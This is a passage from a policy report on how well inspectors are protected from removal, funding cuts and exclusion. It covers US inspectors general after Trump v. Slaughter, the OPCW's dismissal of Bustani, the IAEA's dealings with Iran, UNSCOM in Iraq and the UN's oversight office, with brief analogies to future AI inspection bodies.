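The Education Department lost two heads of its inspector general's office within five months. Sandra Bruce was among those dismissed in January. Her acting successor, René Rocque, told Congress that officials had denied or delayed her office's requests for documents, staff and information during an inquiry into job cuts at the department. Less than two weeks later, in June, Trump replaced her, writing to Congress that new leadership would better reflect his administration's "changed priorities". He could do this lawfully because she was only acting and he chose her replacement from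 an inspector general's office. Rocque had used the reporting right that the act gives inspectors. Her replacement so soon afterwards supports the worry that reporting makes removal more likely, though it cannot prove why Trump acted.

Removal also lets a president choose the next inspector. The Senate confirmed Cheryl Mason as inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs, although she had been a senior adviser to its secretary. She may still be a tough inspector, but a president who can dismiss an inspector with little consequence and appoint someone close to the agency's head does not need to influence the incumbent.

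The White House also withheld money from the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which trains inspectors, investigates complaints against them and publishes their reports on a shared website. The inspectors' offices fund the council from their own budgets, through something like a pooled levy, but the president's budget office has to release the money before the council can spend it. The office declined to do so at the start of the financial year in October 2025, and the council's websites went offline. It released part of the money after two senior Republican senators, Susan Collins and Charles Grassley, objected. The levy kept the council from relying on any one agency, but the budget office could still block its funding.

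### Trump v. Slaughter

The decision Reyes was waiting for, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), concerned a regulator, the FTC. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying that their service was inconsistent with his priorities. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these. On 29 June 2026 the Court held, six to three, that this for-cause protection violated the Constitution.

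Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned from the sentence in the Constitution that vests "the executive Power" in a president. He argued that one person holds that power, so officers who use it act on the president's behalf. The president must answer to the voters for what these officers do, which is fair only if he can remove them. Roberts found support in a 1789 debate in which the first Congress recognised the president's power to remove the heads of the new departments, and in *Myers v. United States* (1926), which let a president dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent.

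*Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) had upheld the same FTC provision on the theory that the commission used only "quasi-judicial" and "quasi-legislative" power, not executive power. Roberts answered that the FTC makes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies on behalf of the United States, and that the Court had since classified all of these as executive work. The majority overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision.

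Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarises her argument that the Constitution does not specifically address removal, that its drafters did not debate the subject at their convention, and that early writers held a wider range of views than the majority admits. Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887, and she thought this long practice should make the Court hesitate. She also predicted "chaos" in the lower courts, because the majority had not said which other officials its reasoning would apply to.

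On the same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, one of its governors, and said that he had cause. The Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* that the administration had failed to give her a chance to argue her case (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined Roberts and the three liberal justices (NPR, *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government’s regulatory structure*, 2026). The Court upheld for-cause protection for the governors because the Federal Reserve continues a "distinct historical tradition" that began with the First Bank of the United States in the 1790s. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why influence over monetary policy should earn an exemption when other sensitive work does not. The exception offers little to new AI inspectors,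 whose office would have no such history.

The ruling did not itself remove any legal protection from inspectors general, because Congress had never given the president's appointees for-cause protection. But it made a law granting that protection much harder to defend, and it may also threaten the rules requiring notice and reasons for a dismissal. Roberts wrote that Congress can no more control the removal power than the pardon power, and government lawyers can cite that passage against the thirty-day notice requirement. Lawyers for the inspectors can reply that having to explain a dismissal does not prevent the president from making it.

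The opinion leaves some room for protecting inspectors from removal. Roberts declined to define executive power and noted that not every office Congress creates has it. He cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which contrasted the power to go to court with powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that merely help Congress legislate. An inspector who only examines and reports could rely on that distinction. American inspectors general would find it harder, because many of their investigators carry firearms, execute search warrants and make arrests. No court has decided whether an office without those powers could have protected tenure inside the executive branch.

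### Lower-ranking officers

The Constitution distinguishes principal officers, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, from inferior officers, who work under a principal officer. Congress may let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint an inferior officer without Senate confirmation. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Navy had discharged a cadet engineer without following the statute on dismissals. The Supreme Court held that when Congress gives a department head the power to appoint an inferior officer, it may also restrict the power to remove that officer.

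*Slaughter* did not mention overruling *Perkins*, but some of its language is broad enough to threaten that precedent. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling might give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. Lower courts have so far read the ruling more narrowly.

Judge Michael Nachmanoff was the first to rule, in the case of Mary Comans, whom the administration dismissed as chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency in February 2025. She had supervised about 450 people and a budget of roughly $45 billion, and the government argued that *Perkins* protects only minor officials with no say over policy. In July 2026 Nachmanoff rejected that argument and held that *Perkins* survives. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026) agree in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*. An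 inferior officer by definition has a superior who can overrule her, and the president can dismiss that superior. They argue that he therefore keeps control without needing to dismiss the subordinate himself.

In October, New York judge Jesse Furman reached the same conclusion about Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor and daughter of the former FBI director James Comey. He held in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (2026) that Congress may generally restrict the removal of inferior officers and that a lower court could not discard nearly two centuries of precedent. He granted her back pay and a retroactive reinstatement, which ended on the date he inferred she had taken another job. The outcome differed from that of the inspectors general because Comey's statute protected her employment itself, so the court could restore what she had lost.

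CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* (2026) reported in August that a federal appeals court would hear another case in the autumn, over the dismissal of two immigration judges. In early December, another judge allowed a dismissed immigration judge's challenge to proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). Baker and colleagues expect the question to reach the Supreme Court soon.

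*Perkins* supports the limits on removing inspectors general appointed by agency heads and boards. But the inspectors who get this protection are chosen by the bodies they watch. Where a board appoints the inspector, *Slaughter* probably lets the president dismiss the board's members at will and appoint others who will vote as he wishes.

The president's removal power also matters to the auditors and investigators who do most of the work. Civil service law lets an agency dismiss them only for cause, after notice and a chance to respond. They normally appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members the president can now dismiss. According to Baker and colleagues, the board has stopped calling itself independent. It has also decided that it has no jurisdiction when the administration uses the president's constitutional power to remove someone it can describe as an inferior officer.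 Comans and Comey got into federal court by arguing that such removals fall outside the board's scheme. A junior auditor with less money and a less prominent case may not get there.

### The board that watches surveillance

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether American counter-terrorism programmes, including surveillance by the intelligence agencies, respect privacy and civil liberties. Congress created it on the recommendation of the commission that investigated the September 2001 attacks. Its five members serve six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board can see classified material and publish reports, but it cannot order an agency to stop anything.

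Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2004, with members serving at the president's pleasure. In 2007 Congress removed that provision and made the board independent of the White House, but it did not add for-cause protection. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democratic members, leaving one Republican. The board needs three members for a quorum, so it could no longer adopt reports as a body.

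Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the dismissals were unlawful. He held that Congress had implicitly protected members from removal by designing a bipartisan board to review and advise on the president's own programmes. An appeals court put his order on hold that July. After *Slaughter*, members of such a board could claim protection only if the courts accepted that reviewing and reporting involve no executive power, the question *Buckley* leaves open.

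Unlike an inspector general's office, this board had no deputies who could carry on its main work. Its critics in the White House could stop that work just by bringing the number of members below three, without suppressing a report or replacing anyone with an ally. A quorum rule normally stops a few members from acting for a whole board, but it also lets whoever appoints the members close the board by leaving seats empty, as the Taiwanese legislature has done to the Control Yuan.

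### The tenure that remains

American law in late 2026 offers inspectors these forms of security:

| Inspector | Who can remove | Limit on removal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general of a large department | President | Thirty days' notice to Congress, with detailed reasons | Reyes found a breach but did not restore the posts |
| Inspector general of an agency with a board | The agency's board | Two-thirds of members must agree | The board is the watched body, and the president can probably replace its members |
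| Postal Service inspector general | Postal governors | Seven-year term, removal for cause | Depends on *Perkins* and on the governors' own security |
| Career auditor or investigator | The employing agency | Cause, notice and a chance to respond | The president controls the appeals board |
| Comptroller General | Congress | Fifteen-year term, removal for cause | Cannot hold executive powers |

Dozens of boards, including the one that runs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, have rules like the FTC's that let the president remove members only for cause. They probably can't rely on those rules after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the case about the president's power to remove FTC commissioners. The cases on removal power don't cover people outside government, so some writers see *Slaughter* as a reason to use private auditors for AI companies.

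### The case for presidential control

The majority in *Slaughter* was concerned with responsibility. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing the executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". If a president cannot remove an official, he can blame that official for whatever goes wrong, and voters cannot vote the official out. In *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, published by the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns for limited government, Caruso (2026) argues that protected commissioners could make policy, enforce it and rule on disputes that affected millions of Americans without a meaningful check on their power. Inspectors general also need a check, because they have armed investigators and can issue subpoenas.

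Protection from removal also does not guarantee a good official. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, recalled that William Humphrey, whose dismissal in 1933 led to the 1935 ruling, was a former Republican congressman. Humphrey had come to the FTC with close ties to lumber interests in the north-west that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. For-cause protection would have kept him in his post. The Court also repeated an older observation that officials who gain independence from the president often become more subservient to Congress.

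These arguments apply less well to inspectors than to regulators. Inspectors general do not set agency policy, and agencies can ignore their recommendations. Just Security argues that their work fits more naturally with Congress's task of finding out how its laws are working. The argument from responsibility can even support protecting inspectors from removal, because voters can hold a president responsible only for faults they hear about. The White House called the inspectors it dismissed in 2025 "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" but gave no evidence about any particular one. Reyes's opinion listed their awards and years of service.

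The president's unlimited power to remove inspectors general does not ensure that a bad one is removed. In 2024 the disciplinary committee of the inspectors' council reported substantial misconduct by Joseph Cuffari, inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, and recommended discipline up to removal. Cuffari disputed the findings. Joe Biden left him in office, and Donald Trump kept him when dismissing other inspectors general. A rule allowing removal only for cause, after a hearing, would also have allowed Cuffari's removal.

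### Proposed repairs

Fixed terms are the easiest option to reconcile with *Slaughter*. Roberts pointed out that James Madison proposed a term of years for the comptroller of the Treasury, "unless sooner removed by the President". A seven-year term would run across administrations and mark any early dismissal as unusual, but the president could still dismiss the inspector. The FBI director has a ten-year term, and Trump dismissed James Comey in the fourth year of his. A president who would hesitate to dismiss an inspector can also wait for the term to end and appoint another.

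For-cause protection would have changed the outcome in *Storch v. Hegseth*, because the dismissed inspectors would have lost years in office instead of thirty days. But a Supreme Court majority has now rejected such protection for the president's own appointees. Congress could try to make inspectors general inferior officers and let department heads appoint them, which would bring them under *Perkins* but allow each department to pick its own inspector. It could instead let judges appoint them, as it did between 1978 and 1999 with the independent counsels who investigated senior officials. Presidents of both parties came to resent those counsels as prosecutors who answered to nobody. Congress could also take away inspectors' powers of arrest and search and defend their remaining role as purely investigative, but that would weaken their fraud cases and rely on an untested legal theory.

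*Protected budgets* guard inspectors general against funding cuts rather than removal. Since 2008 the president's budget request has had to show what each inspector general asked for, and an inspector general may tell Congress if the proposed sum would substantially hinder the work. Congress could go further by providing several years of money at a time, to be released automatically. A guaranteed budget would help an honest inspector general, but it would also help a successor chosen for loyalty, and it would leave congressional committees with one less way to correct waste in the office. Congress has had some success using budgets to put pressure on agencies. It once made the Commerce Department hand over records the department had refused to give its inspector general by threatening the budget of the department's top lawyer. Such pressure protects inspectors general only when Congress is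 willing to apply it.

The most thorough proposal, which Just Security supports, is to move inspectors general to the legislative branch. The model is the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor that works for Congress. The Budget and Accounting Act of 1921 moved this auditing out of the Treasury because Congress did not want the executive to audit itself. The Comptroller General serves a fifteen-year term and cannot be reappointed. Congress can remove the Comptroller General only by impeachment or, for stated causes and after notice and a hearing, by joint resolution. A commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates, but the president still makes the nomination. The office survived early attacks, including Herbert Hoover's attempt to dismantle it by executive order in 1932.

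Moving inspectors general to the legislative branch would give them more security than any other arrangement, but it would also limit their powers. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not hold executive powers, so the inspectors would have to give up making arrests and using search warrants. They might also lose their place inside the agency. An inspector general's staff can often open a department's files and cloud systems directly, whereas auditors at the Government Accountability Office, which is already in the legislative branch, usually have to ask. Losing direct access would seriously hamper inspectors' work, so Congress would have to write a right to it into the new law.

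Moving the inspectors to the legislative branch would also make them depend on Congress for protection. Congress has protected GAO for a century, partly because its members want their own source of information. But a majority from the president's party may not want damaging reports about him, and an opposition majority may want mainly those. The Comptroller General's long single term is the main defence against both pressures, but whichever president is in office when it ends chooses the successor. Gene Dodaro's term as Comptroller General ended in December 2025.

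All these changes need a statute, so either the president whose power they would limit must sign it or two-thirds of both houses must vote to override a veto. In 1920, Woodrow Wilson vetoed the first version of the law creating the Comptroller General because he thought the president should be able to dismiss the new officer. Congress passed it again the next year, and Wilson's successor, Warren Harding, signed it.

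## International weapons inspectors: the OPCW, the IAEA and Iraq

Unlike American inspectors general, who answer to one government, international weapons inspectors work for dozens, most of which have also agreed to let them into their own factories and power plants. Nearly every member state is therefore both a patron of the inspectors and subject to inspection. Sharing power over the inspectors this widely should stop any one state from abusing it, but a few states pay much of the budget, hold most of the useful intelligence and employ many of the people with the right skills.

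### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the treaty that has banned those weapons since 1997. Its inspectors watch states destroy their stockpiles, and they check chemical plants that could make more. A conference of all the member states appoints a director-general for four years, on the advice of a 41-member Executive Council, and may renew the appointment once. The treaty forbids the director-general to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence him. It contains no procedure for dismissing him.

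José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in May 1997. In May 2000, a year before his term ended, the conference reappointed him by acclamation until May 2005. The United States had proposed the early renewal, according to Bustani's letters in the OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002). In February 2001 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, wrote to him praising the organisation's record.

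In January 2002 American officials asked Brazil to recall Bustani. Brazil replied that it was satisfied with him and that his future was not its decision. On 28 February the United States told him directly that he should resign. He refused and offered to let an independent body investigate his conduct, but the United States wasn't interested.

Brugger (2002), in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*, reports that the State Department blamed Bustani for a financial crisis that had cut inspections to 55 per cent of the planned number. A US official called Bustani's attempt to remove his Australian deputy the last straw. The United States also objected to his offering OPCW inspectors for the UN's work in Iraq. Bustani replied that the crisis arose because member states had set budgets too low and then paid late.

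He had other critics. According to Hansard (2002), the record of the British Parliament, Britain's ambassador joined other large contributors in February 2001 in complaining about his cuts to inspections. Trevor Findlay, who ran a London research centre on treaty verification, called the American campaign "ham fisted" and blamed unpaid American dues for part of the trouble. But he also criticised the organisation's management, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002).

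Many of Bustani's supporters suspected that the real issue was Iraq. He was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have opened the country to his inspectors while the United States was considering war. An American official dismissed this theory as silly, and the public record does not settle the question.

The United States paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget. Bustani told governments that it had threatened to withhold its contribution unless he left, and an OPCW official told Brugger of "implicit threats". In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), Bustani said that the American share for that year was €12 million, half of it still unpaid, and asked the delegates whether the OPCW's independence was "this cheap".

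In the Executive Council a motion needed two-thirds of all the members, so an abstention worked as a vote against. An American motion of no confidence in March needed 28 votes and won 17, with 5 against and 18 abstentions. The United States then gathered enough support to call a special session of the full conference, the first in the treaty's history. There a motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast, so an abstention made it easier to pass. Bustani wrote to warn foreign ministers that anyone who wanted him to stay would have to vote no.

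On 22 April 2002 the conference dismissed him with immediate effect, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) lists the seven as Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia. France abstained. The motion would have failed if 18 of the 43 abstaining states had voted against it. The 48 states in favour were only a third of the organisation's 145 members.

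Bustani defended his independence in public, but a speech against him, published by the Acronym Institute, quoted a paper that he gave only to the United States on 5 April. In the paper, he offered to designate an American official as one way to make the special session unnecessary. Even an inspector who argues publicly for equal treatment may bargain in private with the member that can remove him.

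### What the tribunal decided

International officials usually can't sue their employers in national courts, because the organisations have legal immunity. Many organisations instead send employment disputes to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. Bustani filed a complaint there in July 2002, and the tribunal issued *Judgment No. 2232* a year later.

The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no power to hear its dismissed director-general's case, because he was not a member of staff and the conference's vote was a political decision, which staff could not appeal. The judges answered that he was an international civil servant like the people under him, and that ending his appointment early was an administrative act, whatever the politics behind it. The OPCW also objected that he had skipped its internal appeals council. The judges thought it absurd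 to expect him to appeal against a decision of the conference to a body set up under his own authority, and then wait for a final ruling from his successor.

The treaty did not expressly protect Bustani from removal. The OPCW's *Note by the Director-General Forwarding the Legal Adviser's Opinion* (2002) shows that the organisation's own legal adviser had nonetheless interpreted the treaty in his favour. The adviser reasoned that the treaty let the conference appoint a director-general or decline to renew him, and that it had chosen to renew. The tribunal reached a similar result from general principle. It reasoned that the independence of international officials is "an essential guarantee" for them and for the organisations they serve, and that a limited term of office helps protect it. If the body that appoints an official could end the term at its "unfettered discretion", officials would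 be exposed to pressure and political change.

The judges allowed one exception, for grave misconduct, but even then the official must be able to answer the charges before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had no such hearing, and the reasons in the conference's decision were "extremely vague". In effect, the tribunal added for-cause protection to a contract that did not mention it.

The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his pay up to 12 May 2005, less what he had received on leaving. It also awarded him €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million for moral injury and promised to give it to the OPCW's programme for developing countries. The tribunal did not rule on his claim that the conference had given in to a threat over money, because it had already found the dismissal unlawful.

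The tribunal did not reinstate Bustani because he had not asked it to. Reinstating him would have been awkward in any case, because it would have cut short the four-year term of Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, whom the conference had appointed in July 2002.

Bustani did better than the American inspectors general in *Storch v. Hegseth*, who in the judge's view had lost only thirty days of notice. He had lost three years of a fixed term, for which the tribunal could calculate compensation. But the OPCW paid it from its members' contributions, so the United States paid only its usual share. The ruling came fifteen months after the vote to remove him, too late to affect who ran the inspections. A state willing to pay can still remove an independent official, though it now has to expect an adverse judgment.

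### Mohamed ElBaradei's third term

Three years after Bustani's dismissal, the United States tried, more quietly, to replace the head of another inspectorate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, checks that states which have renounced nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. Its 35-nation Board of Governors appoints a director general for four years, with the approval of the full membership, and may reappoint him.

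Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian lawyer, had led the IAEA since 1997. In March 2003 he told the UN Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic, and that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The American-led invasion began within two weeks. American officials also thought him too lenient with Iran, and they opposed him when he sought a third term in 2005. They argued publicly that nobody should run an international organisation for more than two terms, although his two predecessors had served for twenty and sixteen years.

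In December 2004 the *Washington Post* reported that American officials had listened to ElBaradei's telephone calls with Iranian diplomats, looking for something to use against him. People who had read the transcripts told the paper that they contained nothing improper. The United States also looked for a rival candidate, but nobody had come forward when nominations closed. In June 2005, after ElBaradei met the new secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, the United States dropped its objection, and the board reappointed him by consensus. He and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize that October.

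Blocking an official's renewal is normally easier than dismissing them, because it needs no accusation and gives the official no claim for lost salary. ElBaradei kept his post because many governments trusted him after Iraq and none would offer a replacement, but no rule guaranteed either. A single longer term would have given the United States no renewal to block, but it would also have forced him out in the middle of the Iranian dispute that many governments wanted him to handle.

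### How nuclear inspectors get in

ElBaradei's opponents could threaten his job but not his inspectors' access, which depends on each state's safeguards agreement with the agency. The state declares its nuclear material and where it is held, and inspectors check the declaration with measurements, samples and cameras.

Under the IAEA's standard agreement, the director general proposes each inspector by name, and the state has thirty days to accept or refuse. The state can also withdraw its acceptance at any later time, and it doesn't have to give a reason. The agency must then propose somebody else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can take the matter to the board. Governments insisted on the right to refuse because inspectors see industrial and military secrets, and any of them might be a spy.

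The notice an IAEA inspector must give depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. It is a week for most routine inspections and 24 hours for places with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and the agency may make some visits unannounced. The Additional Protocol, a supplement that states can choose to accept, lets inspectors go to places outside the declared facilities on 24 hours' notice. If they are already on a site, they can ask to see another building there on two hours' notice. Under the protocol, an inspector is also accepted unless the state rejects them within three months.

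All member states fund the IAEA through shares based on the UN's scale of contributions, and the United States pays about a quarter. Because the money is pooled, an inspected state has no fee to withhold from its own inspectors. A large contributor can still withhold its share, as the United States did for some months after a 1982 dispute over Israel's place at the agency's general conference.

### Iran picks its inspectors

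Iran has tested these rules more than any other country in recent years. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. On 16 September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several of the agency's specialists in uranium enrichment, the process that can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said this removed about a third of the core group of experienced inspectors for Iran (*IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, 2023). He condemned the decision but acknowledged that the agreement "formally permitted" it.

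Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the inspectors came from three European countries whose governments had treated Iran harshly. A diplomat in Vienna told Dawn (2023) that Iran had removed every French and German member of the team, which already had no Americans or Britons. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), Grossi protested that Iran was punishing inspectors for their governments' statements. Inspectors cannot prevent that kind of exclusion through good conduct. Eslami replied that Iran was within its rights.

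Inspections continued, but with fewer people who understood centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. A state can use this method to weaken inspection while appearing to comply, and to warn the inspectors who remain. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes how two inspectors took pages of a technical questionnaire back to Vienna after visiting the underground plant at Fordow in May 2025, when they should have left them in the agency's office on the site. The agency returned the pages within a fortnight and apologised, saying the pages contained nothing that endangered the plant's security. In August Iran struck both inspectors off the list.

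By then the dispute went beyond individual inspectors. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In August Iran proposed that the agency request access to undamaged sites case by case and negotiate later over the damaged ones. Inspectors would then have needed Iran's permission for each visit, instead of having a right of entry.

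Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on a compromise in Cairo in September. By 19 November the IAEA had reported inspections at many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). The next day the board passed a resolution demanding more information, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped once more.

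In June 2026 inspectors visited the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. They had reached no other declared site in the period covered by the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was, or whether Iran was enriching more. That month the agency's board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution stressing that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally.

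Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September. On 19 November, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that it was still the only place they had inspected in the latest quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Before the first attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, but it had not seen this stock for seventeen months.

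Iran answered that two of the agency's member states had bombed sites the agency wanted to inspect, and that one of them was threatening to do it again. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran refused to discuss inspections under that threat. The agency replies that the agreement stays in force whatever happens, and it has offered to discuss security precautions at the sites. Iran's fear of attack is plainly reasonable, but it doesn't explain why Iran has also kept inspectors from nearly all the undamaged sites, or why it expelled the European specialists two years before the bombing began.

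The IAEA's main remaining protection is that it can say publicly what it does not know. It has told every member state that it cannot confirm where Iran's uranium is. Iran cannot get a clean report by keeping inspectors out, but the report has not gained inspectors any access.

Iran also wrote to the agency in November about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. It wanted assurance that nobody would misuse what inspectors learned. Governments under inspection often raise such concerns to avoid scrutiny, but in Iraq in the 1990s they turned out to be partly justified.

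### The Special Commission in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created a Special Commission to find them and see them destroyed, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. On paper, the commission had stronger access rights than any previous international inspectors. It could go anywhere, at any time, without permission, and its chairman reported directly to the Security Council.

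The UN Special Commission on Iraq had very few staff of its own. Most people who could recognise a nerve gas plant or a biological fermenter worked for governments that had built such things, so governments lent experts and usually kept paying them. The United States also lent a U-2 spy plane to photograph sites. The arrangement was quick and effective. The commission supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions and helped force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had made biological weapons.

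But the inspectors kept arriving at places that Iraqi security men had just emptied. To find out how, the commission began in the mid-1990s to intercept the radio traffic of the units that hid the material, with help from American, British and Israeli intelligence. The same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so information that could help inspectors find hidden documents could also help an air force find him.

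Iraq had long accused American inspectors of spying, and in November 1997 it expelled them. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who chaired the UN inspection commission, withdrew most of the remaining inspectors because he would not let Iraq choose them by nationality. The Americans returned about a week later, after Russia intervened. Butler could refuse because the Security Council had imposed the inspections and Iraq had no right to reject individual inspectors. In 2023, by contrast, the IAEA had to carry on in Iran without its French and German specialists.

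In December 1998 Butler reported that Iraq was not cooperating, and withdrew his staff. American and British aircraft then bombed Iraq for four days. Their targets included many headquarters and barracks of the security units that the commission had been listening to, though how far the intercepts guided the bombing is not public knowledge. Iraq refused to let the commission back afterwards.

Within weeks, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections for its own spying. In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American agents, working as technicians for the commission, had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from its cameras. According to the paper, this went on for about three years without the commission's knowledge. Much of the commission's evidence about Iraqi weapons was sound, but Russia, China and France no longer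 trusted the commission to be neutral, and Iraq had a defensible reason to keep it out.

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission. The new commission's inspectors were UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. The UN paid them from a fixed share of Iraq's oil revenue, which it held in its own account, so Iraq funded the inspections but had no control over the money. The chairman, Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them inspection results in return.

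As a result, some of the old commission's best experts stayed with their governments, and critics in Washington thought Blix would get less intelligence if he gave nothing in return. An AI testing body that borrows engineers from the companies it tests faces a similar choice, since few other people know the systems as well. The new commission's results count in its favour. Between November 2002 and March 2003 it carried out more than 700 inspections and found no stocks of banned weapons. The Americans who searched the country after the invasion didn't find any either.

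### A powerful member, an inspected state and a lender of staff

These pressures differ most in how easily outsiders can see them. The conference dismissed Bustani in a roll-call vote, and a tribunal could examine the decision. Iran announces its exclusions in letters that the agency describes to its board. The misuse of lent staff became public only when officials talked to journalists, and by then the commission had lost its access. An appeal or protest afterwards would not have helped, so the only useful protection was to decide in advance who employed the inspectors and where their findings could go.

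The damage also differed in the three cases. Bustani's dismissal did not stop the OPCW's inspections, though it may have made his successors careful with large contributors. Iran has left the IAEA's leadership alone but cut off access to most of what the agency could inspect. The governments that lent staff to the commission in Iraq did not set out to silence it, but they used its work for their own purposes, which gave Iraq an argument for shutting it out.

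The hardest problem is that protecting inspectors against one of these threats can expose them more to another. International inspectors have no police or soldiers of their own, so when a state is hostile they need powerful member states to back their demands for access. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 because the Security Council had threatened "serious consequences" and American troops were gathering in the region. That pressure got Blix the best access he could have hoped for, but the United States controlled it. On 7 March 2003 he told the Security Council that he needed months more to finish the work. Ten days later the United States advised the inspectors to leave Baghdad, and they left.

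## The United Nations Office of Internal Oversight Services

International organisations that inspect governments also have staff who award contracts, make bad hires and sometimes steal. For its first half-century, the United Nations had nobody with much independence to investigate its staff. The Secretariat, the permanent staff under the Secretary-General, employed auditors and evaluators, but they belonged to the department that ran the administration, and managers often disregarded them, according to GAO's *United Nations* (1997). The Joint Inspection Unit (1993), a small group of inspectors who cover the whole UN system, had found the resources of these audit and evaluation units "seriously deficient".

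The US Congress wanted the UN to have something like an inspector general. In 1994 it passed a law holding back part of the American contribution until the president certified that the UN had an independent oversight office. On 29 July the General Assembly created the Office of Internal Oversight Services in resolution 48/218 B. Senator John Glenn (1994), in *Under Secretary General for Internal Oversight Services at the United Nations*, welcomed the certification that released the last 10 per cent of the money. Eight years later José Bustani accused the United States of threatening to withhold money to get rid of him.

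### One term, with no second to earn

The Secretary-General chooses the head of the office after consulting member states, and the Assembly must approve the choice. The head serves five years and cannot serve again. The Secretary-General, who runs the body the office watches, may remove the head only for cause and with the Assembly's approval.

The office sends its important reports to the Secretary-General, who must pass them to the Assembly unchanged but may attach comments. The bulletin that put the resolution into effect, *Establishment of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (United Nations, 1994), also requires the annual report to list any request for information that managers refused and any recommendation the Secretary-General rejected.

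Nobody can offer reappointment to an inspector who is limited to a single term. In 2005, Mohamed ElBaradei had to wait to learn whether the United States would block his third term as head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. An inspector in that position has a reason to go easy on governments in the year or two before the decision. The UN's rule also goes further than the fixed terms proposed for American inspectors general, whom a president could still dismiss early.

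The limit on the head's term has drawbacks. A good head has to leave just when she knows where to look. Most Secretaries-General have served about ten years, so they can wait for a troublesome inspector to leave and then propose the next one. Vacancies are predictable but aren't always filled on time. In December 2014 the UN General Assembly urged the Secretary-General to find a successor in time for the following July. The new head started on 14 December 2015, according to a United Nations (2016) tribunal order, and for part of that autumn the office was run by an acting head, whom the rules on term and removal did not protect.

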